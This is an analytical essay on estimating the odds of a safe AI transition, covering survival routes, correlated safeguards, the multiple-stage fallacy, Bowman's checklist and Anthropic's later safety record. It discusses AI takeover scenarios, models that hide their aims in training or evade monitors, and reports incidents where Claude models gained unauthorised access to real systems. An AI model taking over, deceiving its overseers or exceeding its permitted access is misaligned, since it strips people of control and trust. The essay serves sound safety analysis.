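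Adding *d* to one item's chance *p* multiplies the total by (*p* + *d*)/*p*, so the same improvement raises the total most where *p* is lowest. Suppose four items stand at 0.9 and the fifth at 0.4, for a total of 0.26. Raising the weak item to 0.5 lifts the total to 0.33, while raising one of the strong items to 1 lifts it only to 0.29. Improving the weak item is the better choice unless it takes more than 2.25 times as much effort, which it might if nobody knows how to do it.

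### When one route is enough

If any one of several routes leads to success, the transition fails only when all of them fail. With independent chances q₁ to qₙ:

P = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

If four independent routes each have a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.59, so success is more likely than not even though each route will probably fail. A planner who overlooks a route will therefore underestimate the chance of success. For example, a fifth route with a 0.5 chance would raise the total to 0.80.

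Here additional effort should go to the strongest route, if raising any route's probability by a given amount takes the same effort. Suppose one route has a 0.6 probability of success and three others have 0.1 each, for a combined probability of 0.71. Adding 0.1 to the strong route raises the combined probability to 0.78, while adding it to a weak one raises it to 0.74.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat survival this way. They describe four routes:

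- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans research that would lead to it.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chance that the first route fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of the four routes has a 50 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. At 10 per cent per route it is about 66 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is one in ten thousand. Because the result varies so much with these estimates, the method is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding how worried either should be.

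The routes also call for different work, some of which conflicts. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a stronger system that can get past the technique destroys humanity in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that some researchers should prepare to turn an accident or near miss into support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They add that this approach may favour making companies pay for accidents afterwards over licensing their products beforehand, although licensing would probably prevent more accidents.

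Trying one route can also damage the others. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) imagines that a frightening accident leads governments towards a ban and research loses its funding. Someone builds powerful AI anyway, largely by letting AI improve itself. People understand the system less well than they would have if research had continued, so they are less able to control it.

A planner can't fix the problem of overlooked routes by adding an entry called "other" either. Grossi shows that if that entry gets an even chance of success, the 6.25 per cent chance of destruction falls to about 3.1 per cent. If "other" contains four separate routes, each with an even chance, the figure falls to 0.39 per cent. Nobody knows how many unknown routes there are, so a planner has no sensible basis for choosing between these numbers.

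### When each item removes part of the risk

An item may also help without being either necessary or enough. If the risk of catastrophe starts at R₀ and each item removes a share *r* of whatever risk remains, the final risk is:

R = R₀ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Four items that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk would lower it from 0.50 to 0.40, 0.32, 0.26 and finally 0.20. Neglecting one of them completely would leave the risk at 0.26. If all four were necessary, neglecting one would make failure certain.

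Karnofsky had this structure in mind when he called his measures a playbook instead of a plan. The next bit of effort should go wherever it removes the largest share of the remaining risk, and there is no need to check first that the other measures are in place. The arithmetic is the same as for alternative routes, with luck as one of the routes. In the example, luck alone gives a 50% chance of success.

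The formula assumes that no item makes anything worse, but some do. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points to measures that restrict who can use or study the most advanced AI, which may help against some disasters. But if the danger is that a few people gain too much power, the remedy might be to spread access widely. Suppose terrorism and a seizure of power each have a 0.1 chance of happening. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.81. If restricting access halves the risk of terrorism but doubles the risk of a seizure of power, the chance of avoiding both falls to 0.76, even though a planner considering only terrorism would count the restriction as progress.

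### Mixed lists

Many real lists probably mix these structures. A developer that wants to hand safety work to trusted AI must keep thieves away from the system (A). It also needs time to check the system, which could come from an agreement with its rivals (B) or from a long technical lead (C). Success requires A and either B or C:

P = a × [1 − (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

If security (A) has a 0.8 chance of success and the two ways of gaining time (B and C) have chances of 0.5 and 0.3, the overall chance of success is 0.52. Adding 0.1 to A raises the overall chance to 0.585, compared with 0.576 for B and 0.56 for C. The next bit of effort should go to security, even though it is already the most likely to succeed, because both ways of gaining time depend on it.

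Disaster can have the same structure. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), disaster happens if people build transformative AI, the AI takes over, and it is either misaligned or impossible to correct. If the chances of these four conditions are p₁ to p₄, in that order, the chance of disaster is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Preventing takeover would be enough for safety by itself, as would preventing anything else that disaster requires. Aligning the AI would not be enough, because it could still take over and be impossible to correct, and any one unmet requirement for safety is enough for disaster.

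### Items that succeed or fail together

So far we have assumed that the items are independent, which is rarely realistic. A government's competence, for example, might affect how well it handles both treaties and security. The table shows how much this matters. In the middle column, institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each necessary item has a chance of 0.95 if they are competent and 0.65 if they aren't, which still averages 0.8. For the routes and the partial measures, the chances are 0.35 and 0.05, which average 0.2.

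| Chance of overall success | Independent items | Items that depend on competence | Items that always succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five necessary items at 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Four alternative routes at 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Four partial measures at 0.2, starting from even odds | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A shared cause makes items tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance of overall success when every item is necessary and lowers it when the items are meant to back each other up. In the mixed example, if an agreement and a long lead would arise only in the same circumstances, the lead adds nothing and the total probability drops from 0.52 to 0.40. If a long lead would make the negotiations fail, so that only one of the two can happen, the total rises to 0.64.

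Grossi applies this to the four survival routes. The best tool for overseeing AI is likely to be other AI, but people could use it for this only if it were aligned. Suppose oversight has a 50 per cent chance of working, and half of that chance depends on aligned AI. If alignment has already failed, the chance that oversight works falls to 25 per cent, and the chance of destruction rises by half, from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent.

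The same problem affects alignment techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always coincide, the chance of total failure is still one in ten.

To see which is closer to the truth, they checked seven real techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI's capabilities or an AI system that hides its aims early in training. Three cheap techniques that fit how companies usually train models shared almost all their weaknesses. The two techniques without most of those weaknesses would cost much more or produce less capable AI. Six of the seven could fail if a model behaved well in training but generalised badly to new situations.

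Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests mostly on reasoning about the techniques rather than on tests of how often they fail together. But their practical advice follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a developer has a technique that fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second technique with the same failure rate doesn't help if it always fails in the same cases. If the second technique instead fails 40 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is 4 per cent.

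### Soares on how much must go right

Soares (writing as So8res, 2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent. He argued that many things must go right to avoid ruin, so disaster can happen in many ways. Some people had taken him to mean the reverse, that a long series of things must go wrong before AI destroys humanity, and couldn't see how he was so confident.

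He lists sixteen conditions in three groups. First, the state of the world must allow someone to use AI well. For example, a leading organisation needs a workable strategy and enough time to carry it out, and governments mustn't get in the way. Second, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, even though they may have to do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. Third, inside the organisation, managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and staff must keep the technology from leaking.

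Soares doesn't multiply the probabilities of his sixteen conditions together. He accepts that some conditions can make up for others (a good enough technical solution might reduce the need for international coordination) and that they are correlated, because they all depend on how competent humanity is. The chance of survival therefore can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many conditions he adds.

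This effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity is competent enough to have a 0.98 chance of meeting each of the sixteen conditions, and that otherwise it has only a 0.5 chance of meeting each one. The chance of meeting them all is then about 7 per cent. Raising the average chance for each condition, 0.548, to the sixteenth power would instead give about 1 in 15,000.

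Soares's pessimism therefore depends much more on his low opinion of humanity's competence than on the length of his list. His main evidence is the response to COVID-19. By his account, the United States government banned private testing and told citizens not to use protective equipment. He expects the response to a warning from AI to be no better. One bad response is weak evidence about future ones, but it is a fair objection to the assumption that a warning would be enough.

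A reader objected that the argument leaves out a necessary premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that there is a lot of room to improve on human intelligence. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and needed about 72 hours of practice to surpass what people had learned in 2,500 years. Bensinger called this a strong hint, not a proof. The example shows how quickly AI can overtake people at a task with fixed rules and unlimited practice, but a takeover would have neither.

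### Karnofsky's "success without dignity"

In April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Karnofsky replied with *Success without dignity*, which put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent even if AI safety stayed a small field.

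His story combines a necessary step with alternative routes. The first AI systems of roughly human ability must turn out to be fairly easy to align. Those systems might then help find a cheap alignment method, demonstrate the danger clearly enough to bring about strict standards, or repair security flaws so well that people can contain even extremely capable AI. Any one of these might be enough.

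If the necessary first step has a chance of 0.5 and each of the three developments has an independent chance of 0.3, the total chance is 0.33. The total can therefore exceed Karnofsky's 10 per cent without any of the individual chances being high.

Karnofsky expected the world's handling of AI to look terrible from close up, with standards that companies can game and security that has gaps. In his view, such measures could still help, just as a mosquito net with large holes may still save someone from malaria. He thought most successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, looked similarly flawed. People who think only a miracle can save humanity may care only about buying time and finding brilliant researchers, but Karnofsky thought good communication or a good reputation with regulators could help too.

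Besides the objection that AI might leap past human ability too quickly, he considered two others: systems with human-level ability might already have dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He rated each of the three as less than 50 per cent likely, but together they could still make failure likely. If the objections are independent, any one would be fatal, and each is 40 per cent likely, there is only a 22 per cent chance that none is true. That chance is enough to support the claim he made at the time. For even odds of success under the same assumptions, each objection would need to be only about 21 per cent likely. Each could be more likely than that if the objections tend to be true together or if one can be true without being fatal.

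By 2025 Karnofsky had become more hopeful. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his interview, he puts the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stays reckless. In the interview itself, he said people would "probably" get a happy ending even if they did a horrible job, though he called this a subjective guess and thought they were taking far too much risk.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that several separate dangers come one after another. Aligned AI wouldn't stop people from using it to seize power, for example, or from mistreating AI systems that have feelings. Karnofsky replied that AI aligned enough to be useful could help with the later problems, so success with alignment makes success with the others more likely. He also thought most of the later failures would do harm without ending civilisation, so avoiding them isn't necessary for survival. Someone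 with a more demanding idea of a safe transition could accept both replies and still count more items as necessary than Karnofsky does.

Partial measures could also be worth almost nothing if the chance of success follows what Karnofsky calls a "logistic success curve". In its standard form, everything that helps or hurts adds up to a score *x*, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−x). At a score of 0, the chance is 50 per cent, and one more point raises it to 73 per cent. At −6, one more point raises it from about 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. Pessimists and optimists could therefore agree on how many points a measure adds but disagree about whether it matters.

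Karnofsky says he has tried and failed to understand why anyone is confident that humanity is at the bottom of the curve. His best guess is that pessimists expect AI to pursue some aim ruthlessly, so any aim that isn't exactly right would be fatal. He thinks AI could be more like people, who have plenty of bad impulses but mostly do useful work and don't try to take over the world.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

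In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a middling probability and multiplying the probabilities together. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 named six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, for a total chance of about 2 per cent. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning put his chance of winning the nomination at 25 per cent, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

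Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. First, people fail to imagine how different the world would have to be for the earlier stages to have succeeded. After Trump's four surprising wins, for example, Silver should have given him much better odds in the fifth stage. Second, people overlook other ways to reach the outcome. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later reference entry, notes that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a convention fight, never took place. Third, people avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

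Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. When Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) ridiculous, Kaufman replied that his figures already did this. One reader doubted that anyone could do it properly for about 30 stages. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 per cent chance of freezing someone and keeping them frozen successfully. If that happened, it would probably be because cryonics had become popular, which would also make it likelier that someone would develop a way to revive people.

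In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the method because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go more smoothly than it will. This also helps anyone working backwards from a safe transition, because a planner who looks only at the whole route could easily miss an unmet requirement that blocks it.

The warning applies to anyone who divides the outcome they consider unlikely into stages. Soares does this with success, though he anticipated the objection, and his answer about competence avoids the worst of the error. Optimists do the same with disaster. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a blogger who pointed out that if disaster requires five stages and each has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of disaster is only 59 per cent. At 80 per cent per stage, it is about a third.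 The blogger knew about the fallacy, and replied that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply.

Long lists of alternatives can mislead too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to an event, then adds up the probabilities, can make almost anything look likely. A pessimist might do this with routes to disaster, and an optimist with routes to survival.

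One check is to break both success and disaster into steps. Suppose a cautious person gives a probability of 0.8 to each of five steps towards success and each of five steps towards disaster. Multiplying the steps gives each outcome a probability of about 0.33. If there is no third outcome, the two should add up to 1, so at least one estimate is badly wrong. Leonard Dung proposes a similar check in a commentary on the four survival routes. A list of ways to survive will miss some, so it should give an upper limit on the danger. A list of ways to be destroyed will also miss some, so it should give a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, there is a mistake somewhere. But these are true limits only if the probabilities on each list are sound, and the multiple-stage fallacy is a reason to doubt that.

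### Evidence about the structure

Experiments can show whether safeguards fail together. Researchers who train models to misbehave could run two monitoring methods on the same attempts. If each method misses 10 per cent of attempts and their failures are independent, about 1 per cent should get past both. If 8 per cent get past both, the second method adds little protection. The result would be less informative about AI capable of seeking out attempts that both methods would miss.

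Whether every company must be careful may depend on the type of danger. Wiblin suggested that terrorists could look for the AI model with the weakest safeguards, in which case one careless company might undo the others' work. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins. For example, police follow many more rules than criminals do, yet the rule of law mostly survives. He conceded that biological weapons might be an exception. Evidence that defenders with better AI can reliably stop attackers with worse AI would support his view, and it could come from cybersecurity well before a pandemic tests the question.

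Another clue is how long people can study AI that is capable enough to be interesting but not yet able to take over. A long period lets them find and correct mistakes, so fewer things have to work the first time. Some earlier writers expected AI to go from the level of a foolish person to Einstein's almost at once. In July 2025, Karnofsky counted two and a half years since AI had passed the lower level, which was a large part of why he had become more hopeful. By the end of 2026, signs that AI was speeding up its own development had given people less reason to count on many more such years.

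Karnofsky also mentions the COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived quickly despite what he considers mostly bad policy, and cheap solar power, which may limit climate change despite a poor response from governments. These examples show that humanity can do badly on many items and still avoid disaster. But they can't show how often this happens when failure would be final, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

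## How far to divide a goal into tasks

Dividing a goal into smaller tasks changes who can work on it. A list of requirements for a safe AI transition could include "improve information security" or "require a colleague to approve every request to access the model weights". The first covers nearly everything that matters, but nobody could tell from it what to do next. An engineer could finish the second within a few weeks, but thieves might still get in some other way.

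### Six levels of detail

Lists of requirements differ in how finely they divide their goals. The table shows one goal, protecting model weights from theft, at levels from the end state down to a job for one engineer.

| Level | What an item at this level is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The outcome the list starts from | Transformative AI arrives without a catastrophe |
| Phase | A period with its own dangers | AI is becoming able to do AI research, and careless or hostile groups want it |
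| Category | A kind of work | Information security |
| Intermediate goal | A change in the world | Leading AI companies can protect their weights from all but the most capable states |
| Project | Something one team can take on | End permanent access to the weights at one company |
| Task with a test of completion | A job that someone can finish | Make each request for access require a hardware key, a written reason and a colleague's approval. The task is complete when outside testers with an ordinary employee's account can't get in without all three |

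The project and the task, but not the test of completion, come from a list of 17 planned security controls that Anthropic published in October 2024. Other controls included planting fake model weights to expose intruders and sweeping offices for listening devices. Few of the 17 had a clear finishing point. A company can "regularly monitor" its software for years without anyone knowing whether the job is complete, so even when a list is detailed, people can't necessarily check whether its tasks are done.

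Karnofsky's four measures from 2023 are categories. The 53 goals in the 2022 survey are one level below those, and the 39 projects Karnofsky named in 2025 are one level below the goals.

Each step down the table relies on the assumption that finishing the lower items will achieve the higher one. Strict access rules don't stop an attacker who hides malicious code in outside software the company installs, so Anthropic's list has separate controls for that. Even perfect protection for the weights wouldn't stop a rival from learning how the company trained them. The engineer who finishes the task in the last row therefore can't tell how much closer the end state is.

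### Bowman's checklist

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, described what he thought the company, or one in a similar position, would need to accomplish for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. Most of the items are intermediate goals. Bowman wrote that the list was his best guess, not a commitment by Anthropic, and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

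He began with seven assumptions, which he considered plausible but not certain:

- AI can reach a broadly human level.
- It can go well beyond that level in most of the ways that matter.
- If human-level AI is possible, it will probably arrive this decade, in a world not wildly different from today's.
- It could speed up AI research so much that substantially superhuman AI follows within a few months or years.
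- Powerful AI could be extraordinarily destructive if people deploy it carelessly.
- Many of these systems will be able to pursue large, real-world goals for long stretches with little supervision.
- Alignment takes real effort, and more of it as AI becomes more capable.

Bowman used "human-level AI" to mean a system that could replace a person in any job suited to remote work, including AI research. He called this transformative AI, although he defined it by what the system can do, not by how much it changes the world.

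Stating the assumptions lets readers see which goals depend on them. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up AI research can keep most of the list but expect to have far more time to complete it. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can remove several items.

Bowman divided the work into three chapters according to what the company's best models can do. He matched the chapters to the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that Anthropic used to rank its safeguards. For model weights, ASL-3 security should stop most thieves, ASL-4 security should stop all but the most sophisticated state attackers, and ASL-5 security should stop even those.

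| Chapter | The company's best models | Safeguards they call for | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Not yet at human level | ASL-2, ASL-3 and perhaps early ASL-4 | 19 |
| 2. Making the AI systems do our homework | About human level, and not dramatically superhuman in most areas | ASL-4 | 6 |
| 3. Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | ASL-5 | 0 |

The first chapter's first goal is to keep Anthropic close to the most advanced AI. The next two are to align early human-level AI well enough to get useful work from it, and to add safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the AI tried to cause it. Much of the rest of the chapter is about showing others that the company has done this. That includes writing a sound responsible scaling policy, building reliable tests for dangerous abilities and learning enough about what happens inside models to give strong assurances.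 Bowman also wanted Anthropic to help society defend itself, prepare for a possible pause and begin work on the welfare of AI systems.

In the second chapter, AI does much of the safety research. The company must protect its model weights from the most advanced states, learn to align substantially superhuman AI and test its systems almost constantly. It must also deploy potentially dangerous systems carefully, treat AI welfare as a major priority and offer tools that help people make high-stakes decisions.

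The third chapter has no goals because Bowman expected the most important decisions to have been made by then. If the company hadn't solved the main safety problems by that point, it probably couldn't recover from a major error. He hoped any remaining decisions would pass to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them.

### An order, deadlines and one company

The chapters put the goals in order, and some subjects come up twice with different standards. In the first chapter, alignment can be imperfect because people won't yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a global catastrophe. By the end of the second, Bowman wanted a complete solution to alignment, or to a related problem such as making AI accept correction. AI welfare grows from a small programme into a major priority.

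The deadlines depend on capability instead of dates. For example, Bowman wanted strong tests for ASL-4 to be ready by the time models required ASL-3, and tests for ASL-5 by the time they required ASL-4. These deadlines still make sense if AI develops faster or slower than expected, whereas a fixed date such as January 2027 might turn out to be years too early or a few months too late.

Nobody can schedule when AI will gain a given capability. If a security project takes two years, the company must forecast when it will need the project and start two years before then. Bowman therefore made better forecasting one of the goals. He also warned that the second chapter might end abruptly if AI began to improve itself quickly.

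Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy tried to build in some warning. Its tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model which passed would still be short of the dangerous capability after effective compute had grown sixfold. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the buffer lasts this many months:

12 × log 6 / log *g*

The buffer gives the company a little over 15 months if effective compute grows fourfold a year, and about ten months if it grows ninefold. If AI then speeds up its own development enough to double the pace of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the company has about five months.

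Bowman's list also has one company responsible for it, so readers can check later what the company did. The drawback is that the list includes what Anthropic needs to remain influential, though a safe AI transition could happen without Anthropic. For example, Bowman called staying close to the most advanced AI "perhaps our top priority" in the first chapter, subject to demanding safety constraints.

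The company also can't do some of the necessary work itself. Bowman wanted several widely trusted organisations to judge whether AI developers had made their systems safe. He considered this the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't directly address, because such organisations would need to be independent of the companies they judged.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised two main objections in a comment on Bowman's post. He thought the strongest security came too late in the plan, and he wanted a clearer account of how it would end.

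Greenblatt argued that a company needs security against even the best-equipped states once AI makes its AI research more than five times as productive. He expected that to happen with the first human-level systems, since Bowman had defined them as able to replace human AI researchers. Bowman's ASL-4 would not protect those systems from the attackers most interested in stealing them. Greenblatt considered getting the timing right the most important improvement anyone could make if transformative AI was close.

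Bowman chose the lower standard because he thought ASL-4 was roughly the most Anthropic could manage without heavily interfering with its research and products. Greenblatt accepted that stricter security would be a large burden, especially if the company introduced it in a hurry. But he expected national security to matter much more by then, and selling AI to the public to matter less.

The second objection was about the empty third chapter. As Greenblatt understood the plan, Anthropic would solve alignment perfectly and then leave the rest to the government. He saw no research projects on the list that seemed likely to produce a perfect solution. He also didn't think Anthropic could leave the last step to officials, because they would probably ask people at AI companies what to do.

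Greenblatt's own end point is a form of the handover to trusted AI. Developers would build AI that could outcompete top human experts by being faster and knowing more, ideally without being more intelligent. People would have to trust it at least as much as they trust well-regarded experts, even when they couldn't check its answers. Greenblatt wanted these systems to have more than three years to work before developers had to build substantially superhuman AI to stay competitive. The systems might use that time to study alignment, arrange a longer delay or look for a completely different way to build AI.

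Greenblatt would also use large amounts of AI labour to gain that time. The AIs could help make international agreements cheaper to enforce, for example by finding better ways to monitor data centres. This adds tasks to Bowman's first two chapters, and a planner would find them only after deciding how the third should end.

Greenblatt's plan avoids having to align vastly superhuman AI within months. But no company can secure a delay of several years by itself unless it is very far ahead, so much of the work would move from Anthropic to governments. People would also have to know that the AI wasn't plotting against them and that it reasoned well about difficult questions nobody else could answer.

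### What Anthropic did with the goals

Bowman said what would count as completion for only a few of his goals, so deciding which ones Anthropic has met takes some judgement. The table covers the goals with the clearest evidence in press reports and the company's later documents.

| Goal in *The Checklist* | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the most advanced AI | Anthropic became one of the leading companies | Met |
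| Meet the ASL-3 security standard | Anthropic adopted it in May 2025, after narrowing it | Met in a weaker form |
| Meet the ASL-4 security standard | Comparable security is now a recommendation for the industry | Dropped as a promise |
| Prepare tests for the next safety level in advance | Anthropic gave up this commitment in March 2025 | Dropped |
| Make early human-level AI reliably harmless | Models broke into real systems during tests | Missed |
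| Use interpretability to give strong assurances | It contributes evidence to safety assessments | Partly met |
| Let trusted outsiders judge safety | Outsiders publish reviews, but executives decide | Partly met |
| Prepare to pause | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, then announced a delay | Mixed |

The security result depends on what the standard covers. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. It reasoned that the weapons risk at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is sensible for one danger, but Anthropic still met an easier goal than the one in the previous version of its policy.

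Anthropic soon dropped two of Bowman's methods for getting early warning. In October 2024, six weeks after he published *The Checklist*, it removed the sixfold buffer because it couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. In March 2025 it gave up its commitment to define tests one safety level ahead, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model could automate entry-level AI research, and doing so required more subjective judgement than the company liked.

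The failures of harmlessness happened partly because safeguards weren't applied everywhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had deliberately switched off some safeguards to test the models' hacking ability, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment then let the models reach the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a long-running gap on platforms that contractors used, where better filters wouldn't have helped because nobody had turned them on.

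Outside scrutiny has improved. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR published a review. Bowman had suggested that Anthropic go further and have its board commit to accepting the decisions of qualified outsiders. Under the current policy, reviewers can publicly disagree with a Risk Report, but the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether its assessment is good enough.

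Bowman wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause so that stopping wouldn't ruin the company. Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause, but it still commits to delaying if it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It can also delay whenever it chooses, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that it was doing so.

Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in release, which Amodei said he might extend in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in general releases. The difference matters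 because a company that delays only a release can keep using the model for its own research. Six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause Bowman wanted Anthropic to be able to survive.

### Finer goals with dates

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing smaller goals, most of them with target dates and some with tests of completion. The goal with the clearest test was to find jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. The comparison covered only filters for biological weapons, although the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons.

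Two security projects were harder to judge. In one, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an AI system's answers come from the model that is supposed to produce them. In the other, it tried doing its research under extreme security. It moved the deadline for the second project's first phase from May to September, gave little attention to physical security and concluded that it had "broadly achieved" the important parts.

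Alignment has proved harder to divide than security. One goal was to check systematically that Anthropic trains Claude in line with its constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic kept the constitution current and used interpretability in its assessments, but tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also reviewed a sample of training data, found nothing that its existing checks had missed, and ended routine reviews of this kind. It retired the goal in October, after which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) had five dated goals, covering security, misuse, monitoring and policy, but none specifically for alignment. Anthropic said it was still thinking about which alignment goals would be most effective.

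Using dates brings back the problem that Bowman's deadlines avoided. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for misconduct and security threats. Anthropic's policy lists this monitoring among its measures for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research, and the Roadmap described such AI as plausible "as soon as early 2027". But Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met that threshold. Unless the company finished the work early, the capability arrived before the safeguard, even though the project was on schedule.

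### Safety cases and when to stop dividing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The people writing it divide one main claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keep dividing until each of the smallest claims rests on evidence that someone can examine. Bowman expected Anthropic to need safety cases at ASL-4, because it wouldn't be able to specify in advance every test that a model should pass.

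The top claim might be that nobody will be able to steal the model weights during the next year. The company would divide this into claims about outside hackers, employees and suppliers, and add a fourth claim that there is no other way to steal the weights. Outside testers who had tried for two months and failed would provide some evidence for the claim about hackers. If nobody had examined the suppliers, the claim about them would have no support, and examining them would be the next task.

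Bowman proposed that Anthropic keep a few detailed drafts of the safety cases it might need and update them often. Researchers would favour technical work likely to fill a gap in one of the drafts, and a small project might be enough to fill one.

Anthropic wrote a pilot report in 2025, partly to find gaps in its safety strategy. Its August 2026 Risk Report divides the case about misaligned AI into eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Another is that, if it has, the company's safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

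One of the eight claims is that Anthropic has considered the right dangers. The argument needs this claim because every other part could be sound even if Anthropic had overlooked a danger. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found a gap of this kind in an earlier Risk Report. METR did not object to how Anthropic presented the available evidence about automated AI research, but METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

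Safety cases suggest a rule for how far to divide a goal. A planner can stop dividing once one person or team could do the work and an outsider could tell whether they had succeeded. If two informed people could examine the same result and disagree about whether the task was complete, the task needs a better test or needs to be divided further. Splitting "end permanent access to the weights" into a separate task for each computer may help the engineer, but a planner choosing between projects doesn't need that detail.

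The rule doesn't work for every goal. Nobody yet knows what evidence would show that AI much more capable than people is aligned, and dividing that claim into 20 smaller ones wouldn't provide it. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know that they have succeeded. When nobody knows how to test a goal, it is more honest to leave it undivided and make finding a test the next research project.

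### Too vague or too detailed

A law against driving too fast can cover fog, ice and a street full of children, but drivers and police may disagree about what it means. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour is easier to enforce, though it permits driving at 50 in fog. Bowman saw a similar tradeoff in writing a responsible scaling policy. A vague policy earns little trust and sets a poor example for other companies, but if the policy is too detailed too early, its writers may misjudge which work will matter and commit the company to "needless costly busywork".

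A vague requirement like "support society's resilience to AI" lets everyone assume that someone else is responsible. A company could count almost any meeting with officials as progress, and a funder would struggle to tell whether the work had failed or whether anyone had tried.

Detailed requirements can direct effort to the wrong place. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. The company later found that this schedule made its teams test often instead of thoroughly, and extended the interval to six months. In the policy's first year, Anthropic also missed one deadline by three days while improving the tests. It counted this as a failure to follow the policy, although the delay probably made the results more useful.

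A detailed goal can also commit people to one method too soon. Anthropic originally called its project for checking the source of a model's answers "provable inference". It changed the name after deciding that formal proof was only one way to get the assurance it wanted. If the goal had specified the assurance but not the method, the researchers wouldn't have needed to revise it.

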